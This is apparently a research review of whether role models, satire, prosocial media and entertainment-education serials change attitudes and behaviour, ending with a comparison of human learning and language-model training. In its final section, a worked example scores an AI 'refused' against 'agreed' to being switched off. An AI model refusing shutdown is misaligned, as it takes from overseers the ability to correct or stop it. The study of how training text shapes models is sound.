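Some trials in real classrooms did have that comparison. Thomas Breda, Julien Grenet and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Are Female Role Models in Steering Girls Towards STEM?*, studied one-hour visits by women scientists to randomly chosen classes in French high schools. Among girls in the final-year science track, the visits raised enrolment in selective science programmes by roughly 30%. The visits worked best when they improved students' picture of scientific careers without emphasising how few women have them. Catherine Porter and Danila Serra (2020), in *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major*, arranged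 for two successful female graduates to give short talks in introductory economics classes at an American university. The share of women who majored in economics rose by eight percentage points, from about 9%.

Both outcomes are real choices made months or more after a single visit, which makes these trials more impressive than most studies of exemplars. But unlike a photograph in a quiz, the visitors could describe a route into the job and answer questions, so the benefit may have come as much from information as from example.

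Role models met every day have less consistent effects. *Does Exposure to Counterstereotypical Role Models Influence Girls' and Women's Gender Stereotypes* (Olsson and Martiny, 2018) reviews some studies in which daughters of women with unconventional jobs had more unconventional plans themselves, and others that found no connection. Mothers also teach their daughters directly and may treat them differently from their sons, so these correlations can't isolate the influence of the example. They give no sign that unconventional mothers generally discourage their daughters from following their example.

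### Siding with the bigot

*All in the Family*, an American comedy of the 1970s, was meant to ridicule prejudice. Its main character, Archie Bunker, is a bigot who argues constantly with his liberal son-in-law, Mike. Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach surveyed 237 American adolescents and 130 Canadian adults about the programme for *Archie Bunker's Bigotry* (1974). Prejudiced viewers enjoyed it as much as other viewers did, but they were more likely to admire Archie more than Mike and to see Archie as the winner.

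The pattern is plausible, and researchers later found something similar with another comedian, Stephen Colbert, who spent years playing a pompous conservative commentator as a parody. Heather LaMarre and colleagues (2009), in *The Irony of Satire*, showed 332 people a clip of him. Liberals and conservatives thought it equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to believe that Colbert meant what he was saying.

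Neither study shows that comedy made anyone more prejudiced. Vidmar and Rokeach surveyed people only once, and viewers who admired Archie presumably held similar views before watching. To show backfire, researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch the programme or something else, then compare their prejudice afterwards. The risk also applies mainly to satire, which shows a bad example and relies on the audience to reject it. Viewers are less likely to misread a character who openly behaves well.

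### Correcting people's beliefs

The best-known claim of backfire is about factual corrections. In *When Corrections Fail*, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010) had people read a news story suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some versions included a correction. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who did not.

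In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the same effect in five experiments with more than 10,000 people. They corrected politicians' claims on 52 subjects, chosen because people might be expected to cling to false beliefs about them. No correction produced a backfire. On average, people moved towards the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side. Nyhan now argues, in *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), that corrections usually help and that the bigger problem is that their effects fade.

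These results concern factual beliefs. Someone can accept that a politician was wrong and still vote for them, or learn that a stereotype is inaccurate and still dislike the group. But the results count against the idea that people generally respond to unwelcome information by believing the opposite.

### Which effects have held up?

Two findings look fairly dependable: role models motivate people less when their success seems unattainable, and prejudiced viewers can enjoy a satire while siding with its target. Researchers haven't shown that either effect leaves the audience worse off than if it had seen nothing. The evidence that suppressing a stereotype makes it rebound is weak, and moral licensing has mostly failed to replicate among people who act unobserved. Licensing may still occur when others are watching. Heavy-handed messages about prejudice may also cause a backlash, but the main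 evidence for this is two small experiments.

Most of these effects depend on motives. Licensing requires a wish to look good to oneself or others, reactance requires resentment of pressure, and discouragement requires comparing oneself with someone else. The main exception is the rebound after suppression. Wegner's explanation requires only a process that keeps checking for the unwanted thought, although resentment may add to the effect.

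## Do people behave better after prosocial stories, programmes and games?

Most research on exemplars measures what people think of a group. Research on prosocial media more often measures whether people help someone afterwards, with help ranging from picking up pens to giving money away. The media also vary widely. According to *A Scoping Review of Prosocial and Antisocial Media Content and Effects* (2025), entertainment researchers have not clearly defined "prosocial", so an average across studies may combine quite different media and behaviours.

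### From watching to acting

The simplest explanation of how media could make people kinder is imitation. A viewer sees someone help, sees it turn out well and does the same. People might also adopt the helper's goal and pursue it in their own way, but the first study in *Inspired to Lend a Hand?* did not find this.

A story might instead bring helpful thoughts to mind and make a helpful response more likely for a while, which psychologists call *priming*. In a 2011 review, *Effects of Prosocial Media on Social Behavior*, Tobias Greitemeyer reports that prosocial media make such thoughts come to mind more easily. Dai (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, found that priming had a moderate average effect on behaviour, which remained after several adjustments for publication bias. However, some well-known priming experiments have failed to replicate. Dai also found that showing people a behaviour affected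 them less if they had come to value that behaviour less, so people don't seem to copy what they see automatically.

Stories could also work through empathy, by getting people used to noticing what others feel. Prot, Gentile and colleagues (2014) combine several of these ideas in *Long-Term Relations Among Prosocial-Media Use, Empathy, and Prosocial Behavior*. In their account, a single film or game works mainly by priming helpful thoughts and improving people's mood, while years of exposure gradually change their beliefs, habits and empathy.

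Finally, people may become so absorbed in a story that they stop arguing with it. Researchers call this *transportation* and have studied it mostly as a way of changing opinions.

### What the meta-analyses found

Coyne and colleagues (2018) pooled 243 effects from 72 studies. People with more exposure to prosocial media were more helpful, felt more concern for others and were less aggressive. The effects were stronger for helping strangers than for helping anyone else, and stronger for everyday helping and helpful thoughts than for donating or volunteering. Results varied with participants' age and region, study design, and whether the medium was active, like a game, or passive, like a film.

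The result for strangers may partly reflect how researchers measure helping. In an experiment, the person who needs help is usually a stranger, often the experimenter, and needs it minutes after the film. Evidence about helping friends and family is more likely to come from questionnaires about everyday behaviour.

Greitemeyer and Mügge, in *Video games do affect social outcomes* (2014), combined 98 studies of violent and prosocial games, with 36,965 participants. Playing prosocial games was associated with more helping and less aggression, and playing violent games with the reverse. The pattern appeared in experiments, one-off surveys and studies that followed people over time. Greitemeyer and Mügge concluded that games cause both short-term and long-term changes.

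Agreement between different kinds of study is reassuring only if the individual studies are sound. *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect* (Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues, 2022) points out that much of the research behind meta-analyses of violent games used poor methods, and that newer meta-analyses that address this find little or no link between violent games and aggression. The criticism is of research on violent games, but some of the same researchers also studied prosocial games, often in the same experiments. *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* notes that most game studies used university students, and often poorly standardised measures, so they provide little evidence about children.

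*Prosocial modeling* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2020) examined the broader question of whether seeing someone else help makes people more helpful. Across 88 studies with 25,354 participants, the average effect was g = 0.45. (Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size.) If you picked at random one person who had seen someone help and one who hadn't, the first would be more helpful about 62% of the time.

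The effect was larger when participants could help the model than when they could only help a third person, which could reflect liking or gratitude more than imitation. It was also larger when the model had helped other people than when the model had helped the participants themselves, so participants were not just repaying a favour. Models who received a reward had more influence, which is consistent with people learning from how an act turns out. The effect was also larger in samples with more women, and it differed between societies.

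Jung and colleagues also discuss publication bias in this research. Such bias may have inflated the average of 0.45, as it probably inflated early estimates of moral licensing.

### Picking up pens and giving away money

Many experiments measure help that requires almost no sacrifice. In the tangram task, a participant chooses puzzles for another person, who can win a prize by solving them. Choosing easy puzzles counts as help and choosing hard ones counts as harm. Kjaervik (2024) provides meta-analytic evidence for this measure, but measuring small acts of help doesn't show how much people would give up for a stranger.

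Greitemeyer and Osswald (2010) had students play a video game for eight minutes and then watched whether they helped pick up pens the experimenter had spilled. Of those who played *Lemmings*, in which the player saves small creatures from walking off cliffs, 67% helped. The figure was 33% after the puzzle game *Tetris* and 28% after *Lamers*, a parody in which the player kills the creatures.

*Failure to Demonstrate That Playing Violent Video Games Diminishes Prosocial Behavior* (Tear and Nielsen, 2013) did not replicate this result. In its closest replication, 9 of 16 *Lemmings* players helped, compared with 11 of 16 *Lamers* players. With groups that small, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 40 percentage points less helping among *Lemmings* players to about 20 points more. This excludes the original 39-point advantage for *Lemmings* players but includes a modest benefit.

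In another of their experiments, helping depended far more on when the pens fell than on which game people had played. 75% of participants helped when the pens fell in the middle of the session, but only 31% did when the pens fell as participants were leaving. The experimenter also knew which game each person had played, which could have affected how he dropped the pens.

Sparks, Fessler and Holbrook (2019), in *Elevation, an emotion for prosocial contagion, is experienced more strongly*, showed some people a three-minute Thai advertisement in which a young man gives money to a beggar, feeds a stray dog and helps a street vendor, and showed others a parkour video. In seven online studies, participants said how likely they would be to let an employer deduct charitable donations from their pay. The advertisement raised this stated likelihood by 0.47 standard deviations.

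In four studies in public places in Los Angeles, participants were paid in cash and could put some of it in an envelope for a children's hospital while the researcher looked away. They gave $2.60 on average after watching the parkour and $3.25 after watching the advertisement, an effect of 0.31. The smaller effect on real gifts suggests that hypothetical questions exaggerate generosity, although the online participants were also different people. Because the donations were private, the 25% increase is unlikely to be just an attempt to impress the researcher. It also shows that prosocial media can increase donations at least briefly, despite the weaker results for donating in the meta-analysis by Coyne and colleagues. The researchers did not test whether anyone was still more generous a week later.

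Sparks and colleagues think the advertisement worked through *elevation*, the uplifting feeling people get from seeing someone do something admirable. Differences in elevation could statistically account for almost all of the increase in real donations, while good mood accounted for about 16%. Their elevation questionnaire included questions about wanting to help, so it partly measured the outcome it was supposed to explain, but measuring elevation by physical signs such as a lump in the throat gave similar results. People who already expected others to be cooperative felt more elevation, so an advertisement like this may have the least effect on the people who most need persuading, those who don't expect others to cooperate.

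It can be hard to tell whether a prosocial game improves behaviour or the game it is compared with worsens it. In *Playing a cooperative game promotes preschoolers’ sharing with third-parties* (Toppe, Hardecker and Haun, 2019), 96 children aged four and five played the same game cooperatively, competitively or alone. Children shared more with outsiders after cooperating than after competing, but those who had played alone were in between. Competition may therefore have reduced sharing as much as cooperation increased it. The type of game made no difference to whether the children included an outsider in their play.

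### Three surveys of children in Singapore

Experiments that use a few minutes of film can't measure the effects of years of exposure. Prot and colleagues surveyed 3,034 children and teenagers in Singapore, whose average age was 11, and repeated the survey one and two years later. The participants named their three favourite video games and reported how long they played each and how often it involved helping. They also answered questions about their own empathy and helpfulness.

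Participants who played more prosocial games described themselves as slightly more helpful, with correlations of .09, .08 and .06 in the three surveys. Prosocial gaming therefore accounted for less than 1% of the differences in helpfulness in each survey. Prosocial gaming in the first survey also predicted slightly more empathy in the second, which predicted more helpfulness in the third. This held after the researchers adjusted for earlier empathy and helpfulness, violent games, total playing time and gender.

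The order of events makes this stronger evidence than a single survey, such as the one in which Prot and colleagues found the same links among 2,202 people in seven countries. They also checked whether helpful children later chose more prosocial games, and found no sign that they did. But nobody assigned the children to games at random. Parents who value kindness might choose gentler games and also keep encouraging their children to be kind, which would produce the same sequence.

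The questionnaires also asked about each game, "How often do you help others in this game?" Two children could play the same game and get different scores because one was more helpful to begin with. Prot and colleagues argue that errors in self-reports would tend to hide a link. That is true of random errors, but a child who likes to seem kind may exaggerate how helpful they are both in games and in real life, which would create a link.

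### Are stories more persuasive than plain messages?

Stories can also change opinions, for example about immigrants or cancer screening. A leaflet that tells people what to think may provoke the reactance described earlier, whereas someone absorbed in a story may not notice the attempt to persuade them or stop to argue with it. But opinions changed this way may be less likely to last, because people tend to keep the ones they have thought through.

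*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared a single story with a single plain message. Researchers tested people immediately afterwards and again 1 to 180 days later. The table shows the advantage of stories as Cohen's d.

| Outcome | Straight after | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.14 | 0.16 |
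| Attitudes | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Beliefs | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Behaviour | No data | 0.15 (four studies) |

These figures compare two messages, so they don't show how much of either message's effect lasted. Suppose a story raises support for screening by 10 points and a leaflet by 8. If those gains later shrink to 3 and 1, the story is still 2 points ahead, although most of its effect has gone.

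One of Oschatz and Marker's analyses casts doubt on their conclusion that the advantage of stories persists. The advantage was smaller in studies with longer delays, by 0.002 for each extra day. They describe this as close to zero, but over 62 days, the average delay, it adds up to about 0.12, most of the overall advantage of 0.16. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 14 studies.

Transportation accounted for a very small part of the immediate advantage and no reliable part of the delayed one. The delayed advantage was smaller in field experiments (0.11) than in laboratory experiments (0.36). Oschatz and Marker included only single exposures, so their results may not apply to the months-long serials tested in field trials.

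Nearly all these studies were about health, so they provide little evidence about whether stories make people kinder. The evidence on kindness is less consistent. *Reading prosocial content in books and adolescents’ prosocial behavior* describes three studies of whether fiction improves how people think about and treat animals. One found a positive effect and two found negative effects.

### Can a story become more persuasive with time?

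*Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) tested whether fiction can gain influence after people finish reading it. Of the 81 participants in Cologne, 58 read *The Kidnapping*, a 19-page story whose characters make 16 claims about the real world, half of them false. In one version, for example, a character claims that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The other 23 participants read an unrelated story. Half the participants then rated how much they agreed with statements on these subjects, and the other half did so two weeks later.

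People who read a false claim agreed less with the truth than those who read the unrelated story. The difference was 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately afterwards and 0.61 points after two weeks.

Psychologists call such a delayed increase a *sleeper effect*. The usual explanation is that people receive a message along with a reason to distrust it, such as an unreliable source. The distrust limits the message's influence at first, but the message becomes more persuasive if people forget the source sooner than the content. With fiction, the reason for distrust would be that the story is made up. Two weeks later, a reader might remember a claim about exercise and the heart but not that it came from a story. Appel and Richter cite earlier research in which readers were worse at tracing claims to a story after a delay, but they did not test whether this explained their own result.

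The evidence that the effect grew is also weaker than it looks. Different people took the test at the two times, with only 29 readers of *The Kidnapping* in each group. The significant result was a larger gap between true and false claims after two weeks, and part of that growth came from the true claims, whose effect rose from 0.00 to 0.15. The effect of the false claims alone rose by 0.27 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.63, so that increase could be due to chance.

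The immediate effect of fiction on beliefs has better support. In *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999) repeated an earlier experiment three times and again found that students accepted unsupported claims from stories. In the original experiment, this happened only when the story was set at another university, but in the replications it happened wherever the story was set.

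The sleeper effect itself has been much harder to reproduce. Psychologists described it in 1949, but so many later attempts failed that interest declined after the 1970s. Researchers have since produced it under narrower conditions, mainly when people read the message before learning that its source is unreliable. Fiction doesn't fit that condition well, because readers usually know from the start that a story is invented.

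Oschatz and Marker did not find that the advantage of stories over plain messages grew with time, but they did not test the sleeper effect directly. Appel and Richter suggest a better test, in which researchers remind some readers of the source of the claims just before they rate them. If the effect grows because readers forget the source, the reminder should remove that growth.

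## What do long-running broadcasts change?

Most of the story experiments described so far presented the story in a single sitting. A serial runs week after week, so its characters become familiar, and whole families or villages may follow it together. Governments and charities use serials for *entertainment-education*, or "edutainment". Writers build a message about a topic such as HIV or ethnic violence into a drama that people would want to follow anyway.

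### A year of radio drama in Rwanda

In 1994, Rwandan extremists killed about three-quarters of the country's Tutsi minority in three months, and the radio station RTLM encouraged the violence. Ten years later, the organisation La Benevolencija produced *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a radio soap opera to promote reconciliation. Its two fictional communities stand for Hutus and Tutsis, since censors would have cut any direct mention of ethnicity. Land runs short, the government favours one community, and the tension leads to an attack. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace.

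Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested the programme in 12 communities, which she matched in six similar pairs. She randomly assigned one community in each pair to hear New Dawn and the other to hear a soap opera about AIDS and reproductive health. Forty adults took part in each community, 480 in all. Once a month for a year, research assistants visited and played four 20-minute episodes, about 16 hours in total. People listened together over drinks, as Rwandans often do, and talked back to the characters. The groups assigned the health soap opera agreed not to listen to New Dawn at home that year, and received tapes of it afterwards.

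At the end of the year, researchers read statements to each person and asked how strongly they agreed. Paluck had sorted the statements into personal beliefs and perceptions of social norms. The table compares New Dawn listeners with health listeners on the statements about New Dawn's themes. It omits three belief statements that also showed no reliable difference.

| Statement | Category | New Dawn listeners |
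|---|---|---|
| Mass violence grows out of small acts | Belief | No difference |
| Bystanders share responsibility for evil acts | Belief | No difference |
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Belief | No difference |
| People can recover from trauma | Belief | Agreed less |
| My children should marry only within our group | Norm | Agreed less |
| It is naive to trust | Norm | Agreed less |
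| We should keep quiet when we disagree | Norm | Agreed less |
| I should never talk about my painful experiences | Norm | Agreed less |
| There is mistrust in my community | Norm | No difference |

New Dawn failed to teach its explicit lessons, and the only belief that clearly changed did so in the opposite direction from the one intended. But responses to most of the norm statements shifted modestly in the intended direction. For example, someone with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their group would have had about a 40% chance after a year of the programme.

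Paluck also observed what people did. At a farewell party, the researchers gave each community a stereo and a set of tapes to share, which were valuable in a poor village. In the health groups, someone usually proposed handing everything to the local authority, and the others agreed. In the New Dawn groups, people more often objected and argued that they could manage the stereo together. Across the six pairs, observers counted seven dissenting opinions in the New Dawn groups and one in the health groups, and the same numbers of remarks about the group's ability to cooperate.

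### Learning what others accept

Paluck explains these results through *social norms*, people's shared ideas of what others do or ought to do. A Rwandan listener may privately dislike the custom of deferring to officials but expect trouble for breaking it. On the radio, people much like her neighbours speak up against their leaders. She hears her own neighbours cheer, and she knows they know she heard it too. Speaking up now seems less risky, so she does, although her private opinions may not have changed.

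This would explain why people became more willing to accept marriage between groups in their own families without becoming more convinced that such marriages bring peace. It also suggests why the programme's lessons failed. Nearly all the participants had been in Rwanda when the genocide began, and 69% said they had lost relatives, so they could check the programme's claims against their own memories. Many objected to the message that violence does not come suddenly, because the killing had surprised them even though tension had been building.

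Ervin Staub and Laurie Pearlman, psychologists who had helped develop the programme's messages, questioned whether Paluck had measured norms. Their objection has some force, because "It is naive to trust" sounds like a personal opinion, and the programme did not change answers to the statement about mistrust in the community, which most clearly describes other people. Paluck replied in *What's in a Norm?* (2009) that answers to the disputed statements correlated with perceived public opinion and with public behaviour, but not with private behaviour. That supports her reading, but questions about what neighbours think would have been stronger evidence.

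The small number of communities is a bigger problem. The study randomised communities rather than individuals, and six pairs allow only 2⁶ = 64 possible assignments. Even if the New Dawn community came out ahead in every pair, a two-sided test based on those assignments could not give a p-value below 2 ÷ 64, or .03. Paluck reports p = .01 for two of the norm statements, using a method that tends to overstate certainty with so few communities. The behavioural result, from the discussions about the stereo, is credible but fragile. The New Dawn group voiced more dissent in four pairs and tied in the other two, which gives p = .125. Adding dissenting and cooperative remarks together puts the New Dawn group ahead in all six pairs, which gives the minimum of .03.

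The experiment also provides little evidence about durability, because the interviews took place at the end of the year of listening. Paluck leaves open whether the new norms would last.

### Three hours of television in Nigeria

*The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* (Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco-Olvera, 2019) tested the third season of *MTV Shuga*, a drama about young Africans, sex and HIV, on 4,986 people aged 18 to 25 in south-western Nigeria. At 54 of the 80 screening sites, chosen at random, participants watched all eight episodes in two sittings a week apart. At the other 26, they watched *Gidi Up*, a drama for the same audience with no educational content (design details from J-PAL's summary, *MTV Shuga*).

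Eight months later, 8.6% of the comparison group reported having had an HIV test, and the figure was 2.5 percentage points higher among *Shuga* viewers. The researchers then gave everyone a voucher for a free HIV test, which 3.3% of the comparison group and about 6.4% of viewers used. The voucher result is stronger evidence of lasting change because it measures what people did after the eight months. A viewer who got tested the week after the screening would still have counted as tested in the survey, even if the programme's influence had since faded.

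Among women who took a chlamydia test, 3.1% of the comparison group and about 1.4% of viewers tested positive. A medical test avoids the problem of people giving the answers they think researchers want. But 3.1% would be only about 24 infections even if every woman in the comparison group had taken the test. There was no effect among men. Viewers did not report using condoms more often, and they were no more likely to choose condoms when researchers offered them a choice between condoms and cash.

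The trial also tested the norm account directly. At half of the *Shuga* sites, participants also saw videos of interviews and statistics about the views of young people in their communities. If the programme worked by showing people what their peers accept, these videos should have strengthened it, but they had no additional effect on attitudes to HIV. Viewers may already have known what the statistics showed, or *Shuga* may already have changed their idea of what was normal. Even so, this was a good test of the norm account, and the result doesn't support it.

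### Short films about violence in Uganda

A much smaller dose, just three short videos about violence, also had effects months later. *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure* (Green, Wilke and Cooper, 2020) studied dramas that encouraged people in rural Uganda to report domestic violence. The organisers held free film screenings and, in randomly chosen villages, showed these dramas alongside the feature films. More than 10,000 people attended in 112 villages, according to an earlier version of the study, *Silence Begets Violence* (2018).

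The films had the narrow aim of encouraging witnesses to report domestic violence. Witnesses often keep quiet because neighbours may accuse them of making up the story. A drama in which people take a witness seriously could make reporting seem safer, even to viewers whose views on violence stay the same.

Innovations for Poverty Action's *A Mass Media Experiment to Reduce Violence Against Women in Rural Uganda* reports on follow-up surveys done eight months after the films. The films had not made people less accepting of violence against women. But villagers, especially women, were more willing to report it to the authorities, and fewer women said there had been violence in their homes in the previous six months. Those six months began about two months after the screenings, so the improvement wasn't limited to the first few weeks.

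The figures on violence depend on women's own reports. If the films had made women more open about abuse, the survey should have recorded more of it, but it recorded less. But women who had seen abuse condemned in public might have felt more ashamed to tell an interviewer about their own. Police records would not avoid this problem, because the films were meant to increase reporting.

### A sitcom about a mosque

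In *Entertainment-Education Effectively Reduces Prejudice*, Sohad Murrar and Markus Brauer (2018) had White Americans watch episodes of an existing sitcom, either *Little Mosque on the Prairie*, a Canadian show about likeable and varied Muslim characters, or *Friends*, whose main cast is White. *Little Mosque* viewers showed less prejudice against Arabs and Muslims on both questionnaires and implicit measures, and the difference remained four weeks later.

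The nine procedures, by contrast, lowered IAT scores for a day or two at most. A sitcom shows several characters in many situations, so viewers may find it harder to treat any one of them as an exception. But the sitcom result comes from a single experiment, much smaller than the large follow-up studies of the contest procedures. It needs a large replication before anyone can conclude that comedy has more lasting effects than the quiz or the rescue story.

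### Soap operas and birth rates

Researchers can't randomly assign a national television audience, but they can sometimes compare places that received a programme at different times. In the 1960s, Brazilian soap operas showed families much smaller than the Brazilian average at the time, as VoxDev's *The power of edutainment* describes. Globo, the network that produced most of the popular soaps, reached different parts of the country in different years. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), by Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea, compares birth rates in places that already had Globo's signal with those in places that did not yet have it.

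Women who could receive Globo were about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year, and the effect was strongest among poorer women and those in the middle or later years of childbearing. Two findings suggest that the soaps themselves caused this, rather than television simply giving people something else to do in the evening. Parents in areas with the signal were also more likely to name their babies after current soap characters, and a rival network that showed mostly imported programmes had no similar effect on births. These findings don't show whether people absorbed a new norm about family size or just wanted the glamorous lives on the screen. Because the soaps never stopped, the study also couldn't measure what happens when exposure ends.

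An American case is much more disputed. *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV reality series that began in June 2009, follows teenagers through pregnancy and the first months of motherhood. It presents a warning rather than a good example. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine (2015) estimated in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* that the series reduced teenage births by 4.3%.

The series reached the whole country at once, so there was no later group to serve as a comparison. Kearney and Levine instead compared areas where MTV had been more popular before the series began with areas where it had been less popular. Suppose births per thousand teenagers fall from 40 to 34 where MTV is popular and from 40 to 36 elsewhere. The extra fall of two is the effect of the programme, provided that births would otherwise have fallen equally in both kinds of area. Economists call this the *parallel trends* assumption.

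David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner challenged that assumption in a 2016 paper and again in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (2020). Areas where MTV was popular also differed in racial make-up and unemployment, and teenage births were falling at different rates in different kinds of places. When they allowed for either difference, the effect disappeared. They also ran the analysis on earlier years, as if the series had started then, and found an "effect" long before it aired.

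Kearney and Levine answered the 2016 paper the same year. They pointed out that the critics had reproduced all of their original results, and that there was no sign of diverging trends from 2005 to 2010, the period they had studied. They argued that one false positive in an earlier period does not rule out a real break in 2009. They also reported that the effect held in nearly every other reasonable version of the analysis.

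The reply is right that a failed test in earlier years doesn't prove the later result wrong. But it does show that teenage births in areas with many MTV viewers could diverge from those elsewhere for reasons unrelated to *16 and Pregnant*, and the estimate depends on this not having happened in 2009. Kearney and Levine also found more internet searches and tweets about birth control when the series was on, which is good evidence that it made people think about the subject, but weaker evidence that it reduced teenage births by 4.3%. The Brazilian study is more convincing because the signal reached different areas at many different times, and a coincidental change in births would have had to follow the same schedule.

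### What the reviews found

Two recent meta-analyses cover this kind of entertainment. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano et al., 2025) combines experiments with films, television and radio from 12 countries, on subjects from prejudice to voting. Its main analysis compares 63 narratives with either no message or an unrelated one. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (Doré, Rebitschek et al., 2025) covers 39 controlled studies about health. Both include many single films as well as serials. The table gives average effects in standard deviations.

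| Outcome | Rahmani and colleagues | Doré and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs or knowledge | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Confidence in one's ability to act | Not analysed | 0.40 |
| Perceived norms | 0.06 (not significant) | Not analysed |
| All outcomes, straight after | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| All outcomes, after a delay | 0.20 | 0.23 |

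The average effect in the broader review was 0.24, which means a randomly chosen viewer would be closer to the programme's message than a randomly chosen non-viewer about 57% of the time.

The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.30. Field experiments are the closest to real broadcasting, and together they don't clearly show an effect. When it was unclear which way a story should influence people, Rahmani and colleagues also counted the effect as positive whichever way it went. This can only raise the average.

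The estimate for norms fits poorly with Paluck's account, since attitudes and behaviour changed while perceived norms hardly did. But only eight studies measured norms, and the interval, −0.19 to 0.30, includes both no effect and a fairly large one.

Several results in the health review depend on excluding one study, in which Bekalu and colleagues found that a story worked much worse than plain information in a public health emergency. Doré and colleagues excluded it after a statistical test identified it as an extreme value, but it is still evidence from a real experiment. When it is included, the immediate effect on all outcomes falls from 0.32 to 0.16 and is no longer significant, and the effect on knowledge also falls and loses significance. The review also found signs of possible publication bias, and only four of its 39 studies used objective measures. Programmes aimed at preventing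 illness had an average effect of 0.32, while those that tried to get people to stop a harmful habit had none (−0.01).

In both reviews, the delayed effects look only a little smaller than the immediate ones, but the two figures come from different studies, so they don't show how much effects fade. Researchers who expect a lasting effect may also be more likely to pay for a second survey. Experiments that test the same people twice are more informative. Rahmani and colleagues report that nearly all of these show a decline, although some effects remain after more than a year.

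### Why do some effects last?

A larger dose does not explain these results well. Rwandans heard 16 hours of drama, Nigerians watched about three hours, and Ugandan villagers saw three short films. The Ugandan and Nigerian effects were still visible after eight months, while the Rwandan experiment had no delayed test. Dose may well matter, since the Brazilian soaps ran for decades, but none of these trials randomly assigned people to different numbers of episodes.

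Two studies test more directly whether sharing the experience with others helps. In a Mexican village, Eric Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, tested a radio drama against violence towards women. People who received it on a CD to hear alone did not change. Those who heard it in public, and so knew that their neighbours had heard it too, became less accepting of violence. The norm account predicts this result, though it comes from a single village. In the Nigerian study, by contrast, inviting randomly chosen viewers to bring friends had no general effect on knowledge or attitudes.

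Talking about a programme can do harm. In Paluck's second experiment, *Is It Better Not to Talk?* (2010), some regions of the Democratic Republic of Congo received a soap opera, and others received the same soap opera followed by a talk show that encouraged discussion. Listeners in the talk-show regions discussed the issues more, but were also less tolerant and less willing to help people they disliked. People who follow the same programme can learn from it what their neighbours accept, which sometimes includes hostility.

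The longest-lasting effects involved one specific act, such as taking an HIV test or reporting a violent husband. People can remember such an act and do it once, without having to keep up a new attitude every day. Its effects may also outlast the film. If one man in a village faces the police, other men may behave differently even if they never saw a screening. But the evidence is mixed, because *Shuga* didn't change condom use, which is just as specific as taking a test. Perhaps condom use is harder to change because it requires a partner's agreement each time rather than a single decision.

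Effects on specific acts may also seem more durable because of what researchers measured. The contest procedures targeted noisy IAT scores, while the broadcasts targeted reports and clinic visits. Nobody has measured both kinds of outcome after both kinds of treatment. The audiences also differed. A Ugandan villager who goes home after a screening lives among people who saw the same films, while an American student who reads a story about a Black rescuer returns to a campus where almost nobody else has read it. The two cases also differ in country, subject and medium. To separate these causes, researchers would have to use one drama and randomly vary how many episodes people see, whether they watch together, and whether the plot promotes a specific action.

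## How is learning in a language model like and unlike learning in a person?

A finding about people supports a prediction about models only to the extent that people and models share the mechanism behind it. For example, moral licensing, in which people behave worse after behaving well, supposedly comes from a wish to look good. If a model has nothing that works like that wish, evidence of licensing in people is no reason to expect it in the model. The model might still behave this way, but researchers would have to show that separately.

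A student's IAT score may return to its earlier level because the student went back to the same campus, and a model's test score may do so because someone retrained the model. The similar outcome doesn't mean that the same remedy will work for both.

### Learning from surprise

In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn that one event predicts another:

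ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

ΔV is the change in the link between a cue, such as a light, and an outcome, such as food. λ is the strongest link the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined prediction from all the cues present, so λ − ΣV measures how surprising the outcome is. α and β are learning rates that depend on the cue and the outcome, respectively.

Suppose αβ is 0.2 and λ is 1. The first time food follows the light, the link grows by 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. After ten pairings it has reached 0.89, and the next pairing adds only 0.02. If a tone now sounds with the light, the tone also gains only 0.02, because the light already predicts the food. Leon Kamin found this effect, called *blocking*, in rats that had learned to expect a shock after a light.

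Language models learn from a similar kind of error. At each point in a text, the model scores every possible next word and turns the scores into probabilities. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the training signal for each word as its predicted probability minus its target. The target is 1 for the word that comes next and 0 for the rest, so the upward push on the correct word is 1 minus the probability the model gave that word.

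A story might read, "When the engineer came to switch it off, the AI agreed." In this simplified example, the model scores only three possible last words, and training changes each score directly by the size of the push.

| Next word | Probability before | Push on its score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed (the word in the story) | 10% | +0.9 | 31% |
| refused | 60% | −0.6 | 41% |
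| hesitated | 30% | −0.3 | 28% |

If the model had already given "agreed" a probability of 90%, the push would have been 0.1 and the probability would have risen only to about 91%. Real training adjusts the weights that produce the scores, in much smaller steps, but it uses the same error.

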